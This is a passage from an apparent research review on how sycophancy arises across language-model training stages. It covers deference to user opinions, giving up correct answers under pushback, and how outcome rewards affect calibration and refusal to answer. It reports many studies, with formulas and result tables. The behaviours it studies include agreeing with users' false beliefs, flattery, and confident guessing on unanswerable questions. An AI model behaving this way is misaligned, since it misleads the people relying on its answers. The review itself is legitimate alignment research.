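Early studies disagreed about whether a model needs rewards for approval to become sycophantic. Researchers often blame these rewards, because agreeing with people is an easy way to please them. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, found that large base models already tended to agree with opinions the user had stated, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. Jerry Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found the same tendency in Google's base PaLM models with 62 billion or more parameters. It grew with scale, and instruction tuning increased it further.

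Two other studies from 2023 suggested that sycophancy arises in post-training. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated part of the 2022 test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy at any size, although later instruction-tuned models clearly showed some. Sharma, Tong and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which responses people preferred in Anthropic's human preference data. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic response over a correct one.

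Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that much of the disagreement comes from treating two behaviours as one. A model may favour an answer because someone endorses it in the prompt, or it may give up its own answer when the user objects. Studies that measure these behaviours separately at each training stage have settled part of the dispute.

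### When preference training amplifies agreement

A human preference for agreement affects a model only if it survives in the reward model and then changes what the trained model writes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They start from the ideal RLHF policy, with its multiplier of exp(R/β) for each response. Suppose the user has stated a false belief. Let a be the starting model's probability of agreeing with it, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average multipliers for agreeing and correcting responses. Training then changes the probability of agreement by

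a(1 − a)(m₁ − m₀) / (a m₁ + (1 − a) m₀).

Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. This is a special case of their Theorem 1, in which the change in any behaviour equals that behaviour's covariance with the multiplier, divided by the average multiplier.

Training can increase agreement with a false belief even when corrections earn a higher average reward. Suppose an SFT model agrees with the belief 30% of the time. Every correction has a reward of 0.5. One in five agreeing responses is warm and well argued and has a reward of 2, while the rest have a reward of 0. The average reward for agreement is therefore 0.4. With β at 10, training lowers the agreement rate to 29.9%. With β at 0.5, the responses with a reward of 2 raise the average multiplier for agreement to 11.7, compared with 2.7 for correction, and the agreement rate rises to 65%.

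Shapira and colleagues also work out which human preferences give agreement a higher average reward than correction. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting response, they convert the share of raters who choose the agreeing one into log-odds. Assuming the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, agreement has the higher average reward if and only if these log-odds average above zero. Correction can therefore have the higher average reward even when most raters prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, if 60% of raters choose agreement in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% do in the tenth, the log-odds average −0.09.

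The theorem shows that rewards can amplify a model's existing sycophancy, but it doesn't explain where that sycophancy came from, which could be an earlier stage of training. The reward has little to amplify in a model that almost always corrects the user, because the factor a(1 − a) is then close to zero.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real rewards favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken view to factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses per prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and correction on the rest. They then had an SFT model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses to choose from grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. A version of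 the model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the SFT version, which suggests that the increase on the first group of prompts can outweigh the decrease on the second.

They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. This happens when users rate replies to their own messages.

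The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it had made the model too sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's account, post-training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. This supports the incentive hypothesis for the increase in sycophancy in this update, although it is a developer's diagnosis and not a controlled experiment. We also can't infer from it how sycophantic GPT-4o would have been after SFT alone.

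### Three models, stage by stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested every major checkpoint of three open models on three kinds of sycophancy:

- **Pushback (SycEval).** The model answers a mathematical or medical question, and the user then argues against the answer in one of four increasingly elaborate ways. The score is how often a correct answer becomes an incorrect one.
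- **Opinions (from Perez and colleagues).** The user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. A model that ignored the user's views would score about 50%.
- **Advice (ELEPHANT).** The user asks for personal advice. The score covers emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing of the problem.

Higher scores mean more sycophancy. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 went through preference training with DPO and then a final stage of RLVR. SmolLM3's preference training used APO, a related method.

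| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
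| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT model's score was at least 92% of the preference-trained model's. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

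The 92% figure sometimes understates the effect of preference training, because it counts sycophancy that the base model already had as an effect of SFT. On opinions, Tülu 3's score rose by 12.7 points at SFT and 7.2 at DPO, so DPO accounted for over a third of the rise. Percentage points also understate changes near the top of the scale. The odds that Tülu 3 would agree with the user rose from 2.6 to 5.6 at SFT and to 11.5 at DPO, so each stage roughly doubled them. In OLMo 3, more than half of the rise on the same test came during RLVR, after preference training had ended.

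The advice scores are the clearest evidence against sycophancy arising from rewards, because they rose by 27 to 35 points between the base and SFT models and changed little afterwards. Most of the increase was in validation and indirectness, while the base models already commonly accepted the user's framing. Some of the increase may be the polite manner that SFT teaches, which isn't always a fault.

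The base models had the highest pushback scores, and the SFT models scored lower in all three families. However, a base model may change its answer whatever the user says, and the score doesn't subtract changes that would have happened without an objection. SmolLM3 also has a checkpoint between the base and SFT models, taken after mid-training, which continues training on a smaller and more carefully chosen mix of text. That checkpoint's pushback score was 24.5%, and SFT more than doubled it. For opinions, most of SmolLM3's increase came during mid-training.

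Yang and colleagues then looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each final model's activations that separated agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and measured how far each training example lay along it. On average, SFT and preference examples scored about the same in SmolLM3, SFT examples scored higher in Tülu 3, and preference examples scored higher in OLMo 3. SFT used about 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each model family came from SFT.

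These averages may be the wrong way to judge preference data, because DPO learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, and the chosen ones lay further along the sycophancy direction in all three families. A preference dataset with a modest average score can therefore still train a model to agree with users. For OLMo 3, adding the direction to the activations barely increased sycophancy in open-ended answers, so the measure may miss much of what makes that model sycophantic.

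### Push and firmness

When two models change their answers equally often, they may do so for different reasons. One may give a lot of weight to the user's claim, while the other was barely committed to its answer in the first place. Yao and colleagues separate these possibilities with two quantities. Firmness is the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one before anyone makes a claim:

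firmness = ln [p(own answer) / p(suggested answer)].

The push is how much adding the claim to the prompt reduces this lead. The suggested answer can win only if the push is at least as large as the firmness.

Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested answer 20%. Its firmness is ln 3, or about 1.1, so a push of 1.5 changes its answer. Another model gives its own answer 95% and the suggested one 1%, so its firmness is about 4.6 and a push of 3 doesn't change its answer. A researcher who counts only changed answers would conclude that the second model is more resistant, even though the claim moved it twice as far.

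Yao and colleagues measured both quantities at 13 checkpoints of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral lines. They asked multiple-choice questions from four datasets, with and without a sentence endorsing one option. The endorsement came from the user, a professor, a stranger or a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Post-training multiplied firmness by about two to twenty, depending on the model and dataset, while accuracy usually changed by only a few points. As a result, the post-trained models tended to change their answers less often than the base models, even though the endorsements pushed them no less.

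The base models already deferred to claims in the prompt, and they deferred more to some sources than to others. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons, such as a professor against an unreliable stranger, in each base model and its released version on each dataset. The two versions favored the same source in 196 of 200 cases. Some of this deference is sensible, since a specialist's opinion is evidence. But the models also deferred more to a user's insistence than to a professor's plain statement, which is harder to defend.

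The effect in base models was small, however. Mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", shifted them toward it between half as much and as much as a professor's endorsement did. An endorsement from a professor or the user added about one logit to the effect of a mention, enough to multiply the suggested answer's odds by 2.7. Post-training raised this addition to between two and four logits in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it about the same in the Llama 3.1 line. So the tendency to defer arises in pretraining, and the post-training recipe affects how strong it becomes.

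### Size and instruction tuning

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, applied the same idea to a wider range of models, 56 open ones with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They used two-option factual questions and kept only those the model could answer correctly without pressure. Claims that an expert endorsed the wrong option changed 55% of answers. A user's own claim changed 17% of answers when the user was very unsure and 47% when the user was very sure. When the prompt mentioned the user's status or a reward but endorsed no answer, fewer than 1% of answers changed.

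Under pressure, instruction-tuned models (the developers' fully post-trained versions) changed 16.3% of their answers, compared with 23.3% for base models on the same items. The main reason was that the correct answer's median lead grew by 10.75 logits. Pressure also shifted the logits more, but post-training had increased their overall scale, and relative to that scale the effect of pressure did not detectably change.

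The benefit of instruction tuning depended on model size. Above 7 billion parameters, instruction-tuned models were usually more robust than their base versions under the most damaging kind of pressure. Of the six pairs in which instruction tuning made a model less robust, five had 4 billion parameters or fewer. In the smallest models, instruction tuning increased firmness only slightly, and pressure swayed the tuned versions more easily than the base versions. Studies could therefore find that post-training causes sycophancy if they test small models, or that it protects against sycophancy if they test larger ones.

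Larger instruction-tuned models were both firmer and harder to push, which doesn't fit the strong form of the lag hypothesis. Larger base models were firmer but slightly easier to push, so their rate of changed answers showed no clear trend once De Marez and colleagues compared items of similar firmness. Ren and colleagues instead found that more capable chat models deferred more to users. They used a different test and older models, either of which could explain the conflict. De Marez and colleagues also compared base and instruction-tuned models on only 87 distinct questions.

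### Giving way to an objection

In these experiments, the claim came before the model answered. Yao and colleagues also tested a version where, after the model answered, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." This reply contains neither a reason nor another answer.

The base models abandoned at most 20% of their correct answers at nearly every level of firmness, and almost none of the firmest. Every post-trained model abandoned answers more often than its base version. The released models abandoned more than half of their weakly held answers, and between 6% and 52% of even the firmest fifth. This comparison excludes OLMo 2's base model because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

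Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was enough to produce sycophancy. In Tülu 3, the rate of capitulation fell after direct preference optimization (DPO) and stayed below its SFT level. In OLMo 2, it rose after DPO and again after the final stage. The OLMo 2 result fits the theory that preference training always causes capitulation, but the Tülu 3 result counts against it.

The effect was much larger when the user named an alternative answer. When "I think the answer is B" appeared in the original prompt, post-trained models adopted the suggested wrong answer on 12% to 52% of the questions they had got right. When the user said it after the model had answered, they adopted it on 61% to 100%. OLMo 2 changed all its firmest answers at every post-training stage. Because firmness made no difference, Yao and colleagues describe this as compliance with the user rather than a response to evidence. The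 released Qwen2.5 model was an exception. It changed nearly all its weakest answers but only about a quarter of its firmest, which it defended more often than its base version did.

The base models also changed some answers when the objection named an alternative. Llama 3.1's base model changed about half its answers, regardless of how firm they were. The claim that pretraining produces deference and post-training produces capitulation is therefore most accurate for objections that offer no alternative.

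Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, also attribute most of the problem to post-training. They tried to mislead models with hints, wrongly labelled examples and fake earlier assistant turns. These cues generally swayed base models much less than post-trained ones, and base models' activations contained a much weaker signal of the cue. This conflicts with the finding that post-trained models often change fewer answers when a claim is in the prompt. The mixture of cues may explain the conflict, since a fake assistant turn resembles a conversation more than a claim placed before the question does. In OLMo 2, they found that the directions in the activations that correspond to these cues were largely established during SFT, before preference training.

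### A longer view of pretraining

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages, 504 of them from pretraining. They gave each model a short moral story and inserted a verdict, as if the model had already judged the narrator's action wrong or acceptable. In one story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The user then disagreed, raised a bare objection or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict.

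The neutral remark is important because an unstable model changes its verdict even without pressure. OLMo 3 7B did so 46% of the time at the end of its first pretraining stage. Huang and Cai subtract such changes before they count a model as yielding to pressure. Their result is a reason to doubt the base models' high pushback scores in Yang and colleagues' table, because those scores are not corrected in this way.

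Even after this correction, most lineages already gave way before post-training, but the behaviour appeared at different points:

- In OLMo 3 7B, disagreement raised the rate of changed verdicts by 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage. After 2,000 steps of mid-training, which introduced instruction data, the effect was 59 points.
- K2-Horizon 3.7B gave way from its first available pretraining checkpoint, with no lasting trend afterwards.
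- Apertus 8B changed little until SFT, which raised the effect from 10 points to 27.

From base to released model, the effect changed by a median of 11 points, sometimes up and sometimes down.

This seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, whose base models mostly kept their answers after a bare objection. One likely reason for the difference is the number of possible answers. If a verdict can only be "wrong" or "acceptable", the model can infer which answer the user wants from "I don't think your answer is right", but it can't if there are four options. Yao and colleagues' results fit this, because their base models did less well on the dataset with two options. Huang and Cai also supplied the first verdict themselves, so a model that abandons it may be returning to its own view, whereas Yao and colleagues counted only correct answers that the model had given itself.

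Huang and Cai also examined which stories made each model give way, and this pattern did form mostly during post-training. They predicted the pattern from each model's earlier checkpoints, after accounting for how the checkpoint behaved without pressure. In the released models they compared most closely, the base checkpoint explained at most 15% of the remaining variation in responses to a stated opinion, while the same model's DPO checkpoint explained 85% to 98%. In the peanut story, disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3 but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's version, although both models have the same Llama 3.1 base.

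Yang and colleagues' average scores would therefore barely change if preference training made a model more sycophantic on some questions and less on others. The scores show that preference training often adds little sycophancy overall, but it could still strongly affect when a model is sycophantic.

### Conflicting results for one model

For OLMo 3 7B, the conclusion depends heavily on the test. Yang and colleagues found that DPO raised the model's three scores by only two to four points. But *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that sycophantic agreement emerges in this model at the DPO stage. In Huang and Cai's moral stories, the chat version gave way somewhat less than the base model.

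These results can all be correct. Blank and colleagues measured whether the model abandoned its own answers when challenged, while two of Yang and colleagues' three tests concern opinions and personal advice. Huang and Cai compared the base model with the finished one, so an increase at DPO could follow a decrease at SFT.

The distinction between deference and capitulation also explains part of the original dispute. Perez and colleagues and the PaLM study put the user's opinion in the prompt, and base models do defer to opinions presented that way. Sharma and colleagues began with instruction-tuned models and included tests in which the user objects to an answer. Post-training makes models more likely to capitulate to such objections. But the distinction can't explain why nostalgebraist found so little sycophancy in OpenAI's base models, because that test also put opinions in the prompt.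 Differences in pretraining data are a more likely reason, given how much the timing varied among Huang and Cai's lineages.

### Could SFT pass on another model's rewards?

Much of the evidence against the incentive hypothesis is that sycophancy is already present after SFT, which uses no reward. However, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models wrote a sizable share of the SFT data in the pipelines they studied, and that those models had themselves been through preference training. If a reward made an earlier model sycophantic, a new model could learn sycophancy by imitating its responses, and the increase would appear at SFT even though a reward had caused it.

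Blank and colleagues found that a model trained on preference data can pick up sycophancy from the model that wrote the favoured responses, even when the data doesn't look sycophantic. Most of OLMo 3's preference pairs consist of a response from Qwen3-32B, which the training favours, and one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. When the researchers replaced DPO with each of six other methods that learn from contrasts between responses, sycophancy ended up at least as high.

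*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a search for the source of sycophancy in the same data. A language model acting as a judge found few sycophantic responses, and removing the 30,000 pairs that a detector ranked as most sycophantic reduced sycophancy only slightly. So a dataset with little obvious flattery can still make a model sycophantic, and Yang and colleagues' scoring of training data could overlook the examples responsible.

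These experiments concern the preference stage, and ordinary SFT may not pass on sycophancy in the same way. SFT trains the model on each demonstration separately, whereas DPO can amplify a small but consistent difference between two sets of responses. But if the demonstrations are openly sycophantic, SFT is enough to teach sycophancy, because it trains the model to reproduce them.

None of the checkpoint studies controls for this possibility. In a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues found that the Stanford Human Preferences data scored lower on their sycophancy direction than either the SFT or the preference data. This is consistent with model-written text being more sycophantic, but the datasets differ in other ways too. A proper test would train copies of one base model on the same prompts, with responses written by people, by a base model, and by chat models whose sycophancy the researchers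 had measured. If only the chat models' responses produced sycophantic copies, the reward used to train those chat models would still be indirectly responsible.

The same problem can affect base models, because some have now trained on instruction data. The sudden increase in OLMo 3 came when mid-training introduced such data. If AI assistants wrote some of it, even a comparison with the base model would underestimate the effect of rewards.

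### Does sycophancy training damage calibration?

A reward for agreeing with false claims might also make a model's confidence less reliable. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this with three copies of Qwen3-8B. One had no further training, one had SFT on 3,000 correct trivia answers, and one had reinforcement learning with GRPO. The GRPO reward was +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident language.

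On 1,000 MMLU questions, ECE was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 after SFT and 0.103 after the sycophancy training. The total increase of 0.006 could easily be chance (p = 0.38), so the experiment did not find the collapse that the paper's title describes.

The study doesn't show that sycophancy training leaves calibration unharmed either. Each ECE estimate has a 95% interval about five points wide, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. Qwen3-8B was also resistant to the training, and had corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts before it began. Sahoo takes a rise in the training loss as evidence that the model changed, but that doesn't establish how sycophantic it became. And since the original model seems to have been instruction-tuned, earlier post-training may have harmed its calibration before the comparison began.

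De Marez and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that repairing calibration could increase sycophancy. Post-trained models resist many false claims because they strongly favor their own answers, and training that reduces overconfidence might weaken that resistance. Raising the temperature after training wouldn't have this effect, because it divides the strength of the model's preference and the influence of the false claim by the same number, leaving the top answer unchanged. The risk comes from training that weakens the preference without making the model less susceptible to false claims.

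## What do rewards for correct final answers do?

An outcome reward gives nothing for a wrong answer, however persuasive, so it avoids the main problem with rewards for approval. But it can still make a model's confidence less reliable, and it gives the model no reason to admit that it doesn't know.

### Higher accuracy with worse calibration

Suppose a model can't tell the questions in a large set apart. On each one it answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and each answer is right that often. If we measure confidence by the share of samples that give an answer, the model is perfectly calibrated. An attempt succeeds when the model says A and A is right, or says B and B is right, so its accuracy is

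0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%.

If the model always outputs A, its accuracy rises to 60%, but its sampled confidence is 100%, so it is overconfident by 40 percentage points.

Multiplying the probabilities this way assumes that, for a given question, the model's choice of A or B on a particular attempt carries no information about which answer is right.

If the model says A with probability q, its average reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q. This equals the average under the improper score from the discussion of log loss, where a forecaster earns the probability it gave to the correct answer. The reward pushes A's logit up by 0.2q(1 − q), which is positive at every q between 0 and 1. Log loss pushes it by 0.6 − q, which turns negative once q passes 60%. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, as in RLHF, would stop q from rising all the way to 100%.

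Now suppose the assumption fails. The questions are arithmetic problems, and the model answers each one correctly on 60% of its attempts. Its most common answer is always right, so the model is underconfident before training. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same underconfidence in base models that reasoned before answering. Training the model to give its most common answer every time makes it both fully accurate and calibrated.

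*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves that, in this favourable case, simple reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0 can bring the probability of the correct response as close to 1 as desired. The proof assumes that each prompt has exactly one correct response and that the model's features can separate it from the alternatives. The number of steps grows roughly in proportion to 1/α, where α is the probability the base model gave the correct response. If α is no better than chance, the number of attempts needed may grow exponentially with the length of the response.

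The damage to calibration should therefore be worst on questions where the model can't learn which answer is right. Real training sets probably contain both these questions and ones where it can, so an outcome reward could correct underconfidence on some questions and cause overconfidence on others.

### Why GRPO doesn't protect confidence

GRPO, a relative of PPO, has the model write a group of responses to each problem. A program scores each response 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the response's advantage is its score minus the group's average. If two of eight responses are right, each right one has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. The update makes a response's tokens more or less probable in proportion to its advantage.

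In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) show that this amounts to comparing every right response with every wrong one. They measure confidence by a response's average log-probability per token. To a first approximation, GRPO raises the average difference in confidence between the right and wrong responses, whereas AUROC depends only on how many pairs have higher confidence for the right response.

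Suppose the right response's leads over the wrong one in three pairs are 1, 1 and −0.5. The average lead is 0.5, and the right response is ahead in two of the three pairs. If training changes the leads to 5, −1 and −1, the average doubles to 1, but the right response is now ahead in only one pair. GRPO's objective has improved, while the model's confidence has become a worse guide to which response is right.

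Wang and colleagues prove that, for any method whose advantages depend only on rewards, raising the average lead doesn't guarantee a better AUROC. They don't prove that AUROC must fall, and they explain only informally why it does in practice. Their explanation is that GRPO overfits easy problems, which makes both right and wrong responses more probable and their confidence harder to tell apart. Sampling may add to the effect, because once training has made unlikely responses rare, the wrong ones that still appear tend to be nearly as probable as the right ones.

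The experiments trained the base models Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B on 20,000 mathematics problems. During GRPO training, accuracy rose and AUROC steadily fell. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, the GRPO-trained models had AUROCs of 0.63 (1.5B) and 0.54 (7B, barely above chance). Models trained with a modified method that gives more weight to pairs in the wrong order had AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.79, with similar accuracy. The modified method also leaves some unreliable examples out of the update, but adding only that change to ordinary GRPO didn't improve AUROC.

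This is fairly direct evidence for the incentive hypothesis. The models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so SFT can't explain the fall during training. The final comparison also changes how the algorithm uses the reward but keeps the same base model and problems.

However, this result doesn't establish that GRPO destroys calibration. Wang and colleagues didn't measure ECE, because average token probability isn't an estimate of the chance of being right. Their AUROC compares attempts at the same problem, so it measures whether a model's confidence can pick out its best attempt, not whether the model can tell which problems it is likely to fail. AIME 2025 also has only 30 problems, and the AUROC includes only those the model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others.

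### When does guessing pay?

Kalai and colleagues explain why a model might guess even when it has reliable information about its own uncertainty. Suppose its best answer has a probability p of being right. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, guessing scores p on average. Guessing therefore has a higher average score than abstaining, even when p is 1%.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its rubric may rank "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains an invented claim.

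A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. If a wrong answer costs k points, the average score for answering is p − k(1 − p), which is positive only when

p > k / (1 + k).

A penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers makes answering worthwhile only when confidence is above t. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, 3 gives 75% and 9 gives 90%. (Kalai and colleagues pair 75% with a penalty of 2, but their own formula gives 67% for that penalty.) Kalai and colleagues propose that mainstream benchmarks state the threshold in the instructions. A model could then do well whatever the threshold, by answering only when its confidence exceeds it.

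This argument is about tests and includes no measurements of what any reward did to a model. Tests can affect training indirectly, because developers prefer models and methods that score well. But many outcome rewards use the same 1-or-0 scoring, so the argument applies to them directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which introduced RLCR, makes the same criticism of these rewards.

Under GRPO, an "I don't know" has the same advantage as a wrong answer. That advantage is negative whenever another response in the group is right, and it is never positive. If two of eight responses are right, for example, it is −0.25, so the update makes refusing less likely. If none are right, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. The pressure against refusing therefore comes from problems the model can sometimes solve. Experiments are needed to find out whether it also makes the model less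 likely to refuse questions that have no answer.

### Training on answerable problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* by using PPO to train two base models and two instruction-tuned models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but they rewarded only correct answers.

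They then measured how often the models refused three kinds of unanswerable question: word problems labelled by people (UMWP), factual questions such as where all the aliens are (SelfAware), and competition problems that an OpenAI model had altered to have no answer (SUM). After training, all four models refused less often on all three tests. On UMWP, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of questions before training and 8% afterwards.

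In a second run, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for refusing to answer them. The table shows refusal rates after each run.

| Model | Training problems | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | All answerable | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% unanswerable | 81% | 94% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | All answerable | 8% | 9% | 2% |
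| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10% unanswerable | 85% | 99% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | All answerable | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10% unanswerable | 79% | 70% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | All answerable | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 10% unanswerable | 4% | 35% | 1% |

In three of the four models, the same algorithm produced almost no refusals or a great many, depending on whether a refusal could earn a reward. So reinforcement learning does not in itself suppress refusals. Training in which a refusal could earn a reward also lowered accuracy on answerable math questions, usually by no more than five percentage points but by as much as ten on a set of 40 contest problems.

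Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average refusal rate barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training set, at which point the rate reached about 90%. This may be because a reward can only reinforce a response that the model sometimes produces. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models for writing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially wrote it about 3.5% of the time, eventually learned to do so reliably, but Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never did. A model that almost never writes "I don't know" could similarly fail to learn that response.

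The high refusal rates are weaker evidence than they look for Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, even outside mathematics. SelfAware, the only factual test, contained no answerable questions, so a model that had learned to refuse every factual question would have scored 100%. The study also counted a model as not refusing if it explained what information was missing but didn't put "I don't know" in its final answer. Even before training, the models' average refusal rates were 20% or less, so the reward made an existing weakness worse.

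### A smaller effect in Tülu 3

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used 20 datasets to test whether language models abstain when a question has no known answer, contains a false premise, lacks essential information or has another problem. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. A caveat or a request for clarification counted as abstaining. Another language model judged whether each response abstained, and its judgments agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

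The Tülu 3 checkpoints show what each stage did. Abstention recall is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained.

| Stage | 8B accuracy | 8B abstention recall | 70B accuracy | 70B abstention recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| SFT | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| DPO | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| RLVR | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

Preference training raised abstention recall by ten points at both model sizes, so rewards don't always discourage abstention. The outcome reward lowered recall by only one or two points, which could be noise. The small drop fits the small rise in confident errors that Huang and colleagues found in the 8B model at the same stage.

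Accuracy hardly changed during RLVR either. The reward may have changed the model too little to show what heavier training would do, which could be one reason the fall was so much larger in Shi and colleagues' experiment. For questions with missing context, the sharp drop in the 8B model came during SFT. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the SFT data contained too few such questions, which would mean the drop came from what the model learned to imitate.

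The study's better-known finding, that reasoning training cuts abstention by 24 percentage points on average, comes from two other models. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B had an abstention recall of 46%, compared with 66% for the Llama model it was built from, and s1.1 32B had 43%, compared with 71% for its Qwen counterpart. Both learned to reason by imitating text from DeepSeek-R1, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of outcome rewards. But DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained on outcome rewards, so those rewards may be indirectly responsible for the drop, just as sycophancy can pass from one model to another through SFT data.

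Both models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain explicitly. This looks like a failure of control rather than monitoring, a distinction Şenol and colleagues borrow from psychology. Kirichenko and colleagues also increased abstention with a system prompt that told models when to decline. Precision fell little, so most of the extra refusals were appropriate.

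### Can reasoning improve stated confidence?

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports results that seem to contradict much of this. The researchers compared six reasoning models with the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same 32-billion-parameter models on six datasets. Each model reasoned about a question, assessed its answer and then chose one of ten confidence levels. The reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

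On TriviaQA, for example, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had an ECE of 0.129, while a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had an ECE of 0.042, although their accuracies were almost the same (71.8% and 72.7%). The instruct model gave over 80% of its answers one of the two highest levels of confidence. On another set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 had a lower ECE than its ordinary counterpart (0.209 compared with 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 compared with 0.643), even though it was seven points less accurate.

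The 60/40 example shows how reasoning can help even when an outcome reward doesn't improve calibration. Suppose the model can now check answer A before giving it, and A passes the check on 80% of the questions where it is right and 40% of those where it is wrong. When A passes, it is right 75% of the time. When A fails, B is right 67% of the time. A model that switches to B after a failed check is right on 72% of the questions, up from 60%.

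An outcome reward therefore encourages the model to check its work and switch answers when a check fails. The check also gives the model evidence it could use to state a well-calibrated confidence, such as 75% or 67%. But the reward is the same if the model states 99% both times. The reward also concentrates the model's samples on one answer, so the model may give that answer every time.

Yoon and colleagues' further experiments support the part of this explanation that concerns reasoning. They interrupted the models at different points and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as they reasoned, but the ordinary models' didn't. In one example, the model's answer to a history question stayed the same, while its confidence fell when it considered another candidate and rose again when it rejected him. Removing such detours from the reasoning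 made calibration worse. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when the prompt included examples of this kind of reasoning. A reward can't explain that improvement, because the models' weights didn't change.

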